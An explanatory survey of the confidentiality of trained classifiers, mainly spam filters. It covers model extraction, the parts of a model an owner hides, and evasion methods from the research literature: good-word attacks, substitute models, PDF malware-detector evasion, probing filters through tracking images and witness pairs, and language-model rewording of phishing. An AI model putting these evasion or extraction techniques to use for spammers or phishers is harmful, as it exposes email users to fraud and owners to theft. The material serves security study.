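# Confidentiality of Trained Machine Learning Models

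## What does it mean to keep a trained model confidential?

A trained machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. A developer gathers inputs with known labels, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and runs a training algorithm on them. The algorithm produces a set of numbers that, together with a formula, turn each new input into a prediction. Spam filters, malware detectors and large language models all fit this description, though a large language model has billions of these numbers and a simple filter may have only a few thousand. The model is confidential to the extent that outsiders cannot learn the numbers, the formula, or anything else that determines how it makes predictions.

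*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists reasons an outsider may want to obtain a confidential model. A spammer who has learnt a filter's rule can word messages to get past it, which is called evasion. A customer or competitor with a working copy no longer needs to pay for the original, so the owner loses the return on the data and labour used to build it. A model can also retain information about its training records, so whoever holds it may be able to infer something about the people in them.

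### A filter with four words

Suppose a spam filter checks each email for four words. Each word's presence is a feature, a measurable property of the input, with value 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. Training gave each feature a weight: +1.2 for "free", +1.6 for "winner", −0.9 for "invoice" and −1.1 for "meeting". The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold of 1.0.

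An email that reads "You are a winner, claim your free prize" contains two of the words, so its total is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, and the filter blocks it. "Free lunch after the meeting" comes to 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 and goes through. Many filters also report how sure they are. Here the reported probability of spam is the logistic function of the total minus 1.0:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 1.0))

This gives 0.86 for the first email, 0.29 for the second, and exactly 0.5 for any email whose total equals the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues write the same formula with a constant β in place of the −1.0, and training sets β along with the weights. An owner may also change the threshold by hand after training, for instance to block fewer legitimate emails.

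Before any of this arithmetic, software has to turn the email into ones and zeros. This step, called feature extraction, usually discards information. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a harmless rearrangement, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot tell them apart. Other filters measure how often a word appears compared with ordinary language, or count short runs of characters. An outsider who learned the weight 1.2, but not which of these methods the filter used, would not know which feature the weight applied to.

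Deployed filters are larger but can work in much the same way. SpamBayes, a statistical filter that Barreno and colleagues studied, gives every word in its training emails a score, roughly an estimate of the probability that an email containing the word is spam. To classify a message, it combines the scores of the message's words and compares the result with two thresholds, then labels the message spam, legitimate or "unsure".

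### What there is to hide

Even the four-word filter has a fair number of parts that an owner might want to keep secret.

| Part | In the example filter |
|---|---|
| Feature set | The four words that count |
| Feature extraction | The code that splits an email into words, and its treatment of variants such as "fr3e" |
| Parameters | +1.2, +1.6, −0.9 and −1.1 |
| Threshold | 1.0 |
| Architecture | A single weighted sum; in a neural network, the layers and the connections between them |
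| Hyperparameters | Settings chosen before or around training, such as the type of model or the strength of the penalty that keeps weights small |
| Training data | The labelled emails |
| Withheld outputs | The probability 0.86, if the user sees only that the email went to the spam folder |

Researchers list the parts separately because an attacker usually knows some of them but not all. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, grades attackers from perfect knowledge to zero knowledge according to whether they have the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) adds the feedback that a classifier gives to an attacker's test inputs, which is why the table includes withheld outputs. *Wild Patterns* notes that the term "zero knowledge" is a little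 misleading, because such an attacker still has some idea of what the training data look like, as anyone who uses email does for a spam filter.

Owners and researchers disagree about which parts of a model to treat as secret. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem et al., 2018) treats the architecture as public and only the weights as private. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh et al., 2021) aims to protect the training program as well, because it usually contains the hyperparameters and the owner's data-handling methods, which may not appear in the model file. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who copy a model's behaviour from those who want its internal design in order to build or improve their own models. The commercial prediction services that Tramèr and colleagues examined gave customers the list of input features,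 because customers needed it to use the models, but Google did not specify its training algorithm.

Some of these secrets are hard to keep for a spam filter. Barreno and colleagues think it is difficult in most situations to use completely secret training data, because the data have to resemble the mail that people receive. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that researchers often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. Under that assumption, confidentiality depends mostly on keeping the weights and the threshold secret.

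### Secrecy of the model and privacy of the data

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) apply these goals to machine learning. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or its training data. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses, and an attack on availability keeps people from getting useful outputs. Barreno and colleagues match the last two to the two kinds of error a spam filter can make. Letting spam into the inbox violates integrity, and sending a legitimate email to the spam folder violates availability.

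In Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy, confidentiality is a defence rather than a separate kind of violation, because an attacker with less information has more trouble causing errors. This seems right for a spam filter, whose users aren't harmed merely because somebody knows the weight it gives the word "winner". It fits less well when the owner sells a model's predictions, because copying the model harms the owner even if it causes no errors.

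NIST (2025), the American standards institute, observes in its taxonomy of attacks that machine learning researchers tend to use "privacy" both for leaks about a model and for leaks about its training data, where security specialists would speak of confidentiality. Either kind of leak can happen without the other. The weight of −0.9 on "invoice" is the owner's secret, but whether a particular person's emails were in the training data is private to that person, and an attacker may be able to find it out without learning a single weight. The owner of a model trained on public documents could also publish every weight without revealing anything private about anyone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, says that, strictly speaking, copying a model targets the model's confidentiality and not an individual's privacy. It still covers both kinds of attack,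 partly because a copy can help an attacker who goes after the data next.

### Who can see what

A person with white-box access can inspect the model's parameters and code. A person with black-box access can only send inputs, called queries, and see the answers. Label-only access is the narrowest form of black-box access, in which each answer contains only the decision. For the email about the free prize, someone with white-box access sees the weights 1.2 and 1.6, someone with black-box access may see "spam, 0.86", and someone with label-only access sees "spam". A large language model that anyone can download gives white-box access, and one available only through a company's interface gives black-box access.

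Definitions of "white-box" vary, which matters when reading claims about attacks. Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users may download it in a form suitable for local use. NIST reserves the term for attackers who know the whole system, including the training data, and calls everything between that and black-box access "grey-box". Papernot and colleagues use a looser definition, which includes any attacker who has some information about the model or its original training data. They also note that black-box access can become white-box access when developers compress models and ship them to smartphones, because a patient phone owner may reverse-engineer the software.

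Black-box access to a prediction service gives an attacker more control and information than a spammer has. Of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016, four returned confidence scores along with the label, and some accepted inputs with features left blank. A spammer has to write an email instead of submitting feature values directly, may not know how the filter extracts features from it, and gets no formal answer. But he can watch for side effects, such as a bounce message, or a request to his server for an image embedded in the email, which shows that somebody opened it. Barreno and colleagues recommend closing such channels but consider it impossible to close them all.

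### Secrecy from someone who may ask questions

Perfect secrecy would mean that outsiders learn nothing about the model. No model that gives useful answers can offer this, because its answers depend on its rule and are therefore evidence about it. A filter that returned the same label for every message would reveal nothing, but it would be useless. If a spammer sends the example filter a message containing "free" and none of the other three words, and the filter blocks it, he learns that the weight of "free" exceeds the threshold. If the filter also returned its probability, 0.55, he could use the logistic formula to calculate the exact margin, 0.2. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) similarly describes copying a model as a problem of designing queries, each of which yields more information about the boundary between labels.

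So a workable definition has to permit what the answers reveal and forbid everything beyond that. Hanzlik and colleagues wrote such a definition for a case in which it is badly needed, namely a provider's model that runs on the customer's own computer, inside a sealed area of the processor. They call the property "ML model secrecy" and define it, as cryptographers do, through a game between an attacker and a referee:

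1. Training produces a public description of the model and a set of secret weights.
2. The attacker, who is in the customer's position, reads the public description and requests the model.
3. The referee runs one of two versions of the game without telling the attacker which. In the real version, the attacker receives the encrypted weights, and the sealed software uses them to answer his queries. In the simulated version, he receives a package that somebody could have made without the weights (in the proof it is an encryption of zero), and the answers come directly from the original model, as they would from a server.
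4. The attacker sends whatever queries he likes and then guesses which version he is in.

The system keeps the model secret if, for any attacker with realistic computing power, the probability that he answers "real" differs by only a negligible amount between the two versions. The fake package contains nothing about the weights, so an attacker who learnt something about them from the genuine package, beyond what the answers had already given him, could use it to tell the two packages apart. If he cannot tell them apart, he has learnt about the weights only from the answers, which he could also have got from a server. Hanzlik and colleagues prove that their system meets this standard provided that the encryption is sound and nobody can forge the processor's certificate that it is running the right program.

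The definition protects only what the owner has designated as secret. In the example, the encrypted package would hold the four weights and the threshold. If the public description listed the four words, the spammer would have them before the game began, and the system would still count as secure.

A larger gap is that the definition does not limit how much the answers themselves reveal. Two owners of the same spam filter can both satisfy it, even if one allows each customer ten queries and returns only "spam" or "not spam", while the other returns the probability as often as anyone asks. In each case the customer learns no more than he would by sending the same queries to a server. Yet the second owner's customers can work out every weight with a little algebra. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this. They think any definition that bounds the leakage from queries has to rest on empirical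 data, and they do not attempt one.

### Measuring how much has leaked

A good way to measure how closely a copy matches the original model is to compare what the two do. Comparing their parameters can mislead, because models with different parameters can behave identically. Doubling all four weights of the example filter and raising its threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 produces a filter that blocks exactly the same emails. No number of label-only queries could distinguish the two, and they would be equally useful to a spammer. Another reason to compare behavior is that exact extraction of machine learning models is impossible, according to NIST, which cites work by Jagielski and colleagues. That cannot be true of every kind of model, because Tramèr and colleagues used confidence scores to recover the exact coefficients of some linear classifiers.

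Tramèr and colleagues therefore count disagreements. Let f be the target model and g the copy, and let d equal 0 when the two give an input the same label and 1 when they do not. The test error is the average of d over a test set D of realistic inputs, similar to those on which the target was trained:

R_test = (1/|D|) × Σ d(f(x), g(x)), summed over the inputs x in D

The uniform error, R_unif, is the same average over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, so every possible combination of features is equally likely. Tramèr and colleagues found that 10,000 such inputs were enough for a stable estimate. They also use a finer comparison when both models return probabilities. For a filter with two labels, this is the difference between the two models' reported probabilities of spam.

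The two errors can differ widely. A copy of the example filter might have the right threshold and the right weights for "free" and "winner" but omit "invoice" and "meeting". The four words make sixteen possible combinations, and the copy mislabels seven of them, so its uniform error is 7/16, or about 44%. For instance, it blocks emails containing "free" and "invoice", which the original lets through. But if only 20 of the 1,000 real emails in a test set contain one of those seven combinations, the copy's test error is only 2%.

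Which figure matters depends on what the copy is for. A test error of 2% would be good enough for a competitor who wants to filter ordinary mail, but not for a spammer, because the copy has missed the words that can carry a message past the filter. The uniform error reflects these missing words, but it becomes a cruder guide as the feature space grows. In a filter with 50,000 word features, an input drawn uniformly contains about half the words, and no spammer sends emails like that. A spammer cares about disagreements on the messages he might send, and neither average measures those separately.

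## How does knowing a spam filter's features help a spammer?

The four-word filter blocks the email about the free prize because its total of 2.8 is above the threshold of 1.0. A spammer who knows the weights can work out that he must lower the total by 1.8. If he adds the line "Invoice attached, see you at the meeting," the words "invoice" and "meeting" subtract 0.9 and 1.1. The total falls to 0.8, and the email gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

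A spammer could also remove or disguise the words that the filter counts as signs of spam. He might write "champion" instead of "winner", or "w1nner", which a person reads correctly but a simple program treats as a different word. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), list other disguises, such as spaces inside words, HTML layout tricks and encoded text. They thought that most spammers of the time worked by confusing feature extraction in this way. Disguises tend to stop working, though, once the owner trains the filter on emails that contain them. Hardly anyone except a spammer writes "w1nner", so the filter learns to treat it as a sign of spam.

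In this example, no single change gets the message past the filter. Deleting "winner" lowers the score most, but still leaves a total of 1.2. Any two changes are enough, whether the spammer adds legitimate words or deletes suspicious ones, so he can choose the pair that least weakens his message. He would presumably add two legitimate words rather than delete his offer.

Knowing the weights matters more in a larger filter. Suppose the filter also had a thousand words that weakly indicate legitimate email, each with a weight of −0.05. A spammer who picked from those would need 36 of them to get the email through, but would need only two words if they chose "invoice" and "meeting".

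### A spammer who knows everything

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out the best attack for a spammer who knows every weight and the threshold. Each change i that he could make has a cost Wᵢ and lowers the email's score by an amount Δᵢ. If the score exceeds the threshold by a gap G, he has to solve this problem:

minimise Σ Wᵢ, subject to Σ Δᵢ ≥ G, summed over the changes he makes

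In the example, G is 1.8. The spammer leaves the email unchanged if the total cost is higher than what a delivered email is worth to him.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method that works in every case, but that gives the filter little protection because rounding the weights makes the problem manageable. If the spammer only wants to add as few words as possible, they can add words in order, starting with the one with the most negative weight. In that case Dalvi and colleagues needed less than 5 milliseconds per email.

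They tried the attack on naive Bayes, a common spam filter that calculates each word's weight separately, from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Their emails came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. They ran the filter at three settings, each with a different penalty for blocking a legitimate email. Before any changes to the messages, between 94 and 165 of the spam messages got through, depending on the setting. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, all 481 got through at every setting. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database, between 408 and 414 got through.

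The attack was probably easier on this mailing list than it would be on ordinary mail, since a linguistics term must be very strong evidence that a message belongs on the list. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the attack. It let through only 93 to 164 of the messages with added words, about as many as the ordinary filter had let through before the attack. But it had to know the spammer's costs and method, so the spammer would also have reason to keep those secret.

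### Guessing the good words

Few spammers have a copy of a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer could evade a filter by guessing which words it treats as legitimate. They trained on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested on 10,000 later messages from other users. They dropped features that occurred fewer than ten times, which left just under 290,000, mostly words from the subject and body along with some properties of the message headers.

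They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on these messages. With two labels and features that are either present or absent, a maximum entropy filter is logistic regression, so it uses the same formula as the four-word filter. They set both thresholds to block 10% of legitimate email. This rate is high partly because users had labelled some messages wrongly. When the thresholds were set to block 5% instead, the filters were more vulnerable, as expected with higher thresholds.

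To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a list of words whose weights sum to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam delivered. They tried three ways of choosing words without access to the filter.

Adding random dictionary words to spam made it harder to get past the filter. An estimated 132 of them would double the margin by which the naive Bayes filter blocked the median spam. Spammers had been padding their emails with random words for some time, so an out-of-place dictionary word had become slightly suspicious.

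The other two methods used collections of ordinary English. One took the most common words in each collection, and the other ranked words by how much more common they were in that collection than in a public archive of spam. The table shows estimates of how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

| Source of ordinary English | Common words, naive Bayes | Common words, maximum entropy | Common but rare in spam, naive Bayes | Common but rare in spam, maximum entropy |
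|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet posts, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Adding common words to a spam message lowers its score, but a spammer would have to attach several pages of them. Some of these word counts are extrapolations, and nobody could carry out those attacks as described because the lists held at most 1,000 words. Choosing words by comparing ordinary text with spam works much better. With the best collection of text for each filter, 112 or 149 words would be enough, which is about a paragraph. The spammer needs only old news or Usenet posts and a collection of other people's spam.

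Other tests from the period gave less consistent results. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming recalls his own experiment, in which only 0.04% of spam padded with random words was delivered. Wittel and Wu took a very short advertisement for a spyware remover and made 1,000 padded versions for each length of padding. With 100 random words, the SpamBayes filter labelled 978 of the versions "unsure". With 100 common English words, it labelled 943 legitimate. But a second filter, CRM114, caught every version, and common words tended to raise its spam score. Wittel and Wu suggest that CRM114 may have recognised suspicious sequences of words, in which case the padding targeted the wrong features. According to Graham-Cumming, critics also objected that the test emails had very little header information, which most such filters rely on heavily.

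Paul Graham, a programmer who helped to popularise statistical spam filters, makes a more basic objection. In a passage that Graham-Cumming quotes, he argues that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and family and the vocabulary of his work, which differ for each recipient and which a spammer can't find out. This is a good argument when a filter is trained on one person's mail, but not when the same filter is used for everybody, as Lowd and Meek did because individual users had labelled too few messages. One list of good words then works on every mailbox, and the spammer can spread the effort of finding it over millions of emails.

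### Why the more accurate filter had more to exploit

At the same rate of blocked legitimate email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Its most extreme weights were also much larger. On the rescaled measure, its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. A spammer could get the median spam message through the maximum entropy filter with two words of that strength, but would need eight of the most negative words in naive Bayes to get it through that filter.

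The difference comes from how the two filters learn. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's frequencies alone. Maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels as closely as possible. It can therefore give a large weight to a word that decides otherwise doubtful cases and a small weight to one that mostly repeats the evidence of other words. The maximum entropy filter's average positive weight was less than half that of naive Bayes. Concentrating the weight in a few words can improve accuracy on ordinary mail, but a spammer who finds those words needs few others to get past the filter.

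Lowd and Meek checked this by training another maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Spammers who could test words by querying the filter then needed 60% to 100% more words, but this filter was still easier for them to beat than naive Bayes.

A spammer who can only guess has more trouble finding the heavily weighted words. Guessing generally worked better against naive Bayes than against maximum entropy. With the Reuters list, a spammer needed 112 words to beat naive Bayes and 735 to beat maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek point out that naive Bayes calculates its weights in a very similar way to dividing a word's frequency in ordinary English by its frequency in spam. A spammer who chooses words by this ratio is therefore in effect training a rough copy of naive Bayes, and that copy is a poor match for maximum entropy. With the exact training data and settings, the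 spammer could reproduce all the naive Bayes weights.

### Training a substitute

A spammer can evade the filter more deliberately if he knows which features it uses. He collects his own set of spam and legitimate emails, extracts the same features, and trains a substitute model. He can read the substitute's weights and test as many messages on it as he likes without the filter's owner noticing. When he finds a message that the substitute lets through, he sends it to the real filter. If the real filter also lets it through, the attack is said to transfer.

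Transfer is plausible because both models learn from similar mail. If "invoice" mostly appears in legitimate email, it will probably have a negative weight in each, though perhaps −0.8 in one and −0.9 in the other. These differences can still mislead the spammer. Suppose his substitute has the right threshold but gives "free" 0.9, "winner" 1.3 and "meeting" −1.4. The prize email scores 2.2, and adding "meeting" lowers it to 0.8, so he expects it to pass. The real filter scores the same message 1.7 and blocks it. A prudent spammer would also add "invoice" to leave a margin for errors in his copy.

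### Features, training data or algorithm?

Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), tested how well such attacks transfer to a working system and which knowledge helps most. They attacked PDFrate, an online service that estimates whether a PDF file is malicious. Its classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the percentage of trees that vote "malicious". The classifier used 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and public documents described 135 of them. The researchers found ways to change 68 of the 202, though for 33 of those they could increase the value but not decrease it.

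They made the changes by exploiting how PDFrate extracted features. PDFrate searched a file's raw contents from beginning to end, whereas a PDF reader follows an index and ignores anything inserted in a particular gap near the end. Adding the text "obj obj" in that gap could raise one of PDFrate's counts from 5 to 7 without affecting how the file opened or what its malicious code did.

The attacker knew these features in every experiment, but the experiments differed in whether he also had PDFrate's training data, its algorithm, both or neither. An attacker without the training data used about 10,000 PDF files that the researchers had gathered separately. An attacker without the algorithm trained a support vector machine, a quite different kind of classifier, as his substitute. Šrndić and Laskov used two methods to disguise 100 malicious files. Mimicry copied the feature values of a harmless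 file as far as possible. The gradient method changed features in the direction that lowered the substitute's score fastest, while keeping the file similar to harmless ones.

Before the attack, 97 of the 100 files scored 100%. An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to about 34% with the gradient method and 42% with mimicry. Also knowing the algorithm lowered the mimicry result to 37%. An attacker who knew the features and training data but not the algorithm reached 29% with the gradient method. Knowing all three lowered the median to 28%, only six points lower than the best attack based on features alone.

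Šrndić and Laskov conclude that features matter most and training data second. They never tested an attacker who lacked the features, because they knew of no technique for such an attack. They inferred the importance of features from how little other knowledge helped an attacker who already had an incomplete list of them. PDFrate was also an easy target because its features were published and easy to manipulate. The researchers say that the features of more prominent malware detectors are harder to find out and to manipulate.

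PDFrate's training data also let an attacker tell in advance whether an attack was likely to succeed, a benefit that the median scores don't reflect. An attacker who trained his own random forest on the separately gathered files would have expected his disguised files to score about 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. When he used PDFrate's own training data, his copy predicted 29% and the actual score was 28%. An accurate prediction would be valuable to someone who gets only one attempt.

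A substitute can be useful even if it is a poor copy. The support vector machine trained on the separately gathered files was 99.5% accurate on files of that kind but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files. The gradient attack built on it still lowered PDFrate's median score from 100% to about 34%. One reason may be that the attack pushed files far into the region that the substitute classified as harmless, which left room for the substitute's errors.

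Knowing which features are important helps only if the attacker can change them. PDFrate's designers had considered an attacker who gives the most important features values typical of harmless files. When Šrndić and Laskov repeated this attack by editing the feature values directly, PDFrate's accuracy fell sharply. The attack had little effect when they edited actual PDF files, because they could change only five of the top ten features and some changes interfered with others. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that appending text to the end of a malicious program is much easier than changing the requests it makes to the operating system, and that a careless change may stop the program from working. A spammer is less constrained, because adding a paragraph to an email doesn't break it.

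### Words the filter doesn't watch

Developers often reduce the number of features, because a model with too many may learn chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), found that using fewer features can make evasion easier. The four-word filter is an extreme case. A spammer who knows the four words, even without their weights, can write "Complimentary prize for our champion", which means much the same as the blocked email and scores zero.

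Earlier work had underestimated such substitutions because of how it measured cost. A standard measure adds up the features that differ between the email the spammer wanted to send and the one he sends:

cost = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is 1 if the original email contains word i, x′ᵢ is the same for the altered email, and aᵢ is how much the spammer cares about that word. The measure counts replacing "money" with "cash" as two changes because it alters two features. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable words and count a swap within a group as no change. This understates the effect of the swap when the synonym is less persuasive, but it is more accurate than treating "cash" and "money" as unrelated.

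Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on emails from the Enron collection, using between 5 and 1,000 features, and simulated spammers who could make only limited changes and test queries. Without an attack, the error typically stopped falling after a certain number of features. With spammers present, the best number of features was higher, and spammers who replaced words with similar ones could do more damage. To counter this, Li and Vorobeychik tried giving each group of similar words, such as "money" and "cash", a single feature. This often beat methods designed for adversaries on the Enron emails, but did relatively poorly on the linguistics mailing list.

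### Rewriting by language models

A large language model can disguise spam more skillfully than synonym lists and padding can. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences. A spammer can now ask a model to reword the whole email in the tone of an ordinary business message. This is likely to remove many suspicious words and add many innocent ones, even without any information about what the filter measures.

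There is some evidence that rewording messages helps them get past filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a study in which rewording by a language model substantially reduced the detection of phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into revealing information or opening something harmful. The study tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint, and simpler classifiers including logistic regression.

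How often detectors catch rewritten phishing emails depends heavily on the detector and the rewriting method. *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025) compares relatively free rewriting, synonym replacement, and rule-based rewriting. Changing only the method, with the same original emails, significantly changed what the detectors caught. Changing the language model also affected detection. On one set of phishing emails generated with DeepSeek, a detector called SecureNet caught 7.4%, while one using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, caught 87.8%.

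So a spammer with a language model has less need for detailed knowledge of a filter's features on a first attempt, at least if the filter relies on wording. The model also partly replaces the list of good words that spammers used to need. But the XGBoost detector would still catch most of those emails, and without information about the filter, the spammer wouldn't know whether to try another model, another style of rewriting, or a change to something other than the text. Rewording the body doesn't change the sender's address or the message headers, which a filter may also use as features.

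## How much can a spammer learn from a filter's yes-or-no answers?

A spammer who can find out which of his messages reached the inbox no longer has to guess what the filter measures. The easiest way to find out is to open an account with the email provider, send test messages to it, and see which ones end up in the spam folder. Each test message is a query that returns only a label, spam or not spam. The operators of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, kept email accounts to check that new message templates could get past filters.

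A spammer learns much less from a test account if every recipient has a filter trained on his own mail. The spammer then needs an answer from the recipient's mailbox, which a tracking image can provide. The Register's *E-mail ‘bug’ danger overstated?* (2000) describes how it works. The email contains a link to a one-pixel image on the spammer's server. When the recipient opens the message, the mail program fetches the image, and the server logs the request. The spammer learns from the log that the address is valid and that the message probably got past the filter.

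Becker (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, quotes the programmer Tim Peters on how to turn this into an attack on one person's filter. The spammer sends that person thousands of messages containing different sets of words, and puts the recipient's address in each image link so that he knows who opened which message. He then fills his sales pitch with words from the messages that got through. Becker suspected that this much effort might be unnecessary, since different personal filters may still share biases.

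John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tried a similar attack on himself. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters*, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter that learned which words to add. Coding Horror's *POPFile vs. POPFile* reports that the evil filter beats the good one, provided the spammer gets feedback.

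Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, discusses a real spam email that contained both random words and a tracking image, the parts a spammer would need to learn which words get past a filter. This doesn't prove that the sender was tuning the words, because he may only have wanted to know which addresses were live.

Padding spam with random words is an inefficient way to probe a filter. At the 0.04% delivery rate that Graham-Cumming reported for such spam, about four of 10,000 test messages would get through. A lack of response is also hard to interpret, because the filter may have blocked the message, the recipient may have ignored it, or the recipient's mail program may not load images.

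### Two messages that differ by one word

Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker learns very little if the filter blocks every message he sends. For example, neither "invoice" nor "meeting" alone gets the prize email through, so a spammer who tested the two words separately might conclude that neither helps, although adding both would get it delivered.

The spammer would do better to test words on a message that the filter only just classifies as spam. To find one, he starts with a legitimate message and turns it into a spam message one word at a time, first removing words and then adding them, until the filter's answer changes. The last two versions differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a witness, because it proves whether the word counts towards spam or against it.

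Suppose the spammer knows that "invoice meeting" gets through. He removes both words, adds "free", and then tries the remaining words with "free". He sees only the last column of this table.

| Test message | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | −1.1 | passes |
| (empty) | 0 | passes |
| "free" | 1.2 | blocked |
| "free invoice" | 0.3 | passes |
| "free meeting" | 0.1 | passes |
| "free winner" | 2.8 | blocked |

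The empty message and "free" are the witness pair. After six queries the spammer knows that "free" counts towards spam and that "invoice" and "meeting" count against it. He doesn't know any of the weights or the threshold.

The message "free" is 0.2 above the threshold, so only a word with a weight of −0.2 or lower can get it through. A word with a weight of −0.05 would fail the test, but the spammer has little use for such words. The method has more trouble when the witness pair differs by a very heavily weighted word, because the blocked message may then be so far above the threshold that no other single word can bring it back. Lowd and Meek say that this is rare when the filter has many features, and that the spammer can start again from a different pair of messages.

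### Good words found by testing

Lowd and Meek built two attacks on this idea and ran each 100 times against their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. The spammer tested words from a 23,000-word dictionary. In the simpler attack, First-N, he adds each word in turn to the barely blocked message, keeps the words that get it through, and stops when he has as many as he wants.

The other attack, Best-N, also looks for the strongest good words, by making the message harder to get past the filter. Suppose the example filter had a fifth word, "agenda", with a weight of −1.9. "Invoice", "meeting" and "agenda" would each get the message "free" delivered, so the spammer can't use that message to rank them. But if he adds "winner" to the message, "invoice" and "meeting" no longer suffice, while "agenda" lowers the total to 0.9 and gets the message delivered. Each suspicious word separates the good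 words that outweigh it from those that don't. The spammer keeps narrowing the list until he has the best n words or makes no further progress.

The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter, and the average number of queries needed to find those words. The first row is the best result from guessing.

| Attack | Words, naive Bayes | Queries | Words, maximum entropy | Queries |
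|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

A spammer who can test words against the filter can get half of the blocked spam past either naive Bayes or maximum entropy by adding 30 words or fewer. Maximum entropy was mostly harder to beat by guessing, but it is easier to beat by testing, because the spammer can find the words it weights heavily. Even the simple attack on maximum entropy needs fewer words than the thorough attack on naive Bayes.

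Best-N takes between 16 and 20 times as many queries as First-N. Whether the shorter list is worth the extra queries depends on how much mail the spammer sends. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but think that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A spammer attacking one person's filter would have a much harder time, because he would have to get his victim to open a good share of several thousand test messages.

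### The cheapest message that gets through

A spammer can use a list of good words in many emails. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) also studied a spammer who wants to get one particular email past a filter while changing it as little as possible. They call this task the adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) problem.

The spammer has an ideal email, the one that would sell best if it arrived. He also knows one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. He can submit any message and learn its label, which learning theorists call a membership query. He measures the cost of altering his email as a weighted sum of the changes, where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Li and Vorobeychik later criticised this measure. Removing the product's name would presumably cost more than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek call the costs uniform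 if every aᵢ equals 1, so that the total cost is the number of words the spammer adds, removes or disguises.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through. For the prize email under uniform costs, it is 2. The spammer succeeds within a factor k if he finds a message that gets through and costs at most k times the minimum. A type of filter is "ACRE k-learnable" if some method always finds such a message with a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. Roughly, adding features then lengthens the attack by a manageable amount, whereas each added feature could double the work of an exponential attack.

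Unlike the usual standards in learning theory, this one doesn't require the attacker to predict the filter's decisions on mail in general. He only needs to find one message that passes and is close to the spam he wants to send.

Some filters would reveal very little to such an attacker. Lowd and Meek describe a rule that lets through exactly two messages. If the spammer knows only the one that is of no use to him, he can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations. But this rule would be useless as a spam filter. Lowd and Meek proved that filters based on weighted sums, which people do use, are much easier to attack.

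### Features that can take any value

If the features are continuous, such as a length or a proportion, the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes. He finds a witness pair and adjusts the feature that differs between the two messages until he is almost exactly at the threshold. He then moves that feature by one unit, which puts the message's score about that feature's weight away from the threshold. From there he changes each other feature on its own until the answer flips. If a feature has to move twice as far as another to flip the answer, it has half the weight. The number of queries for each feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision he wants.

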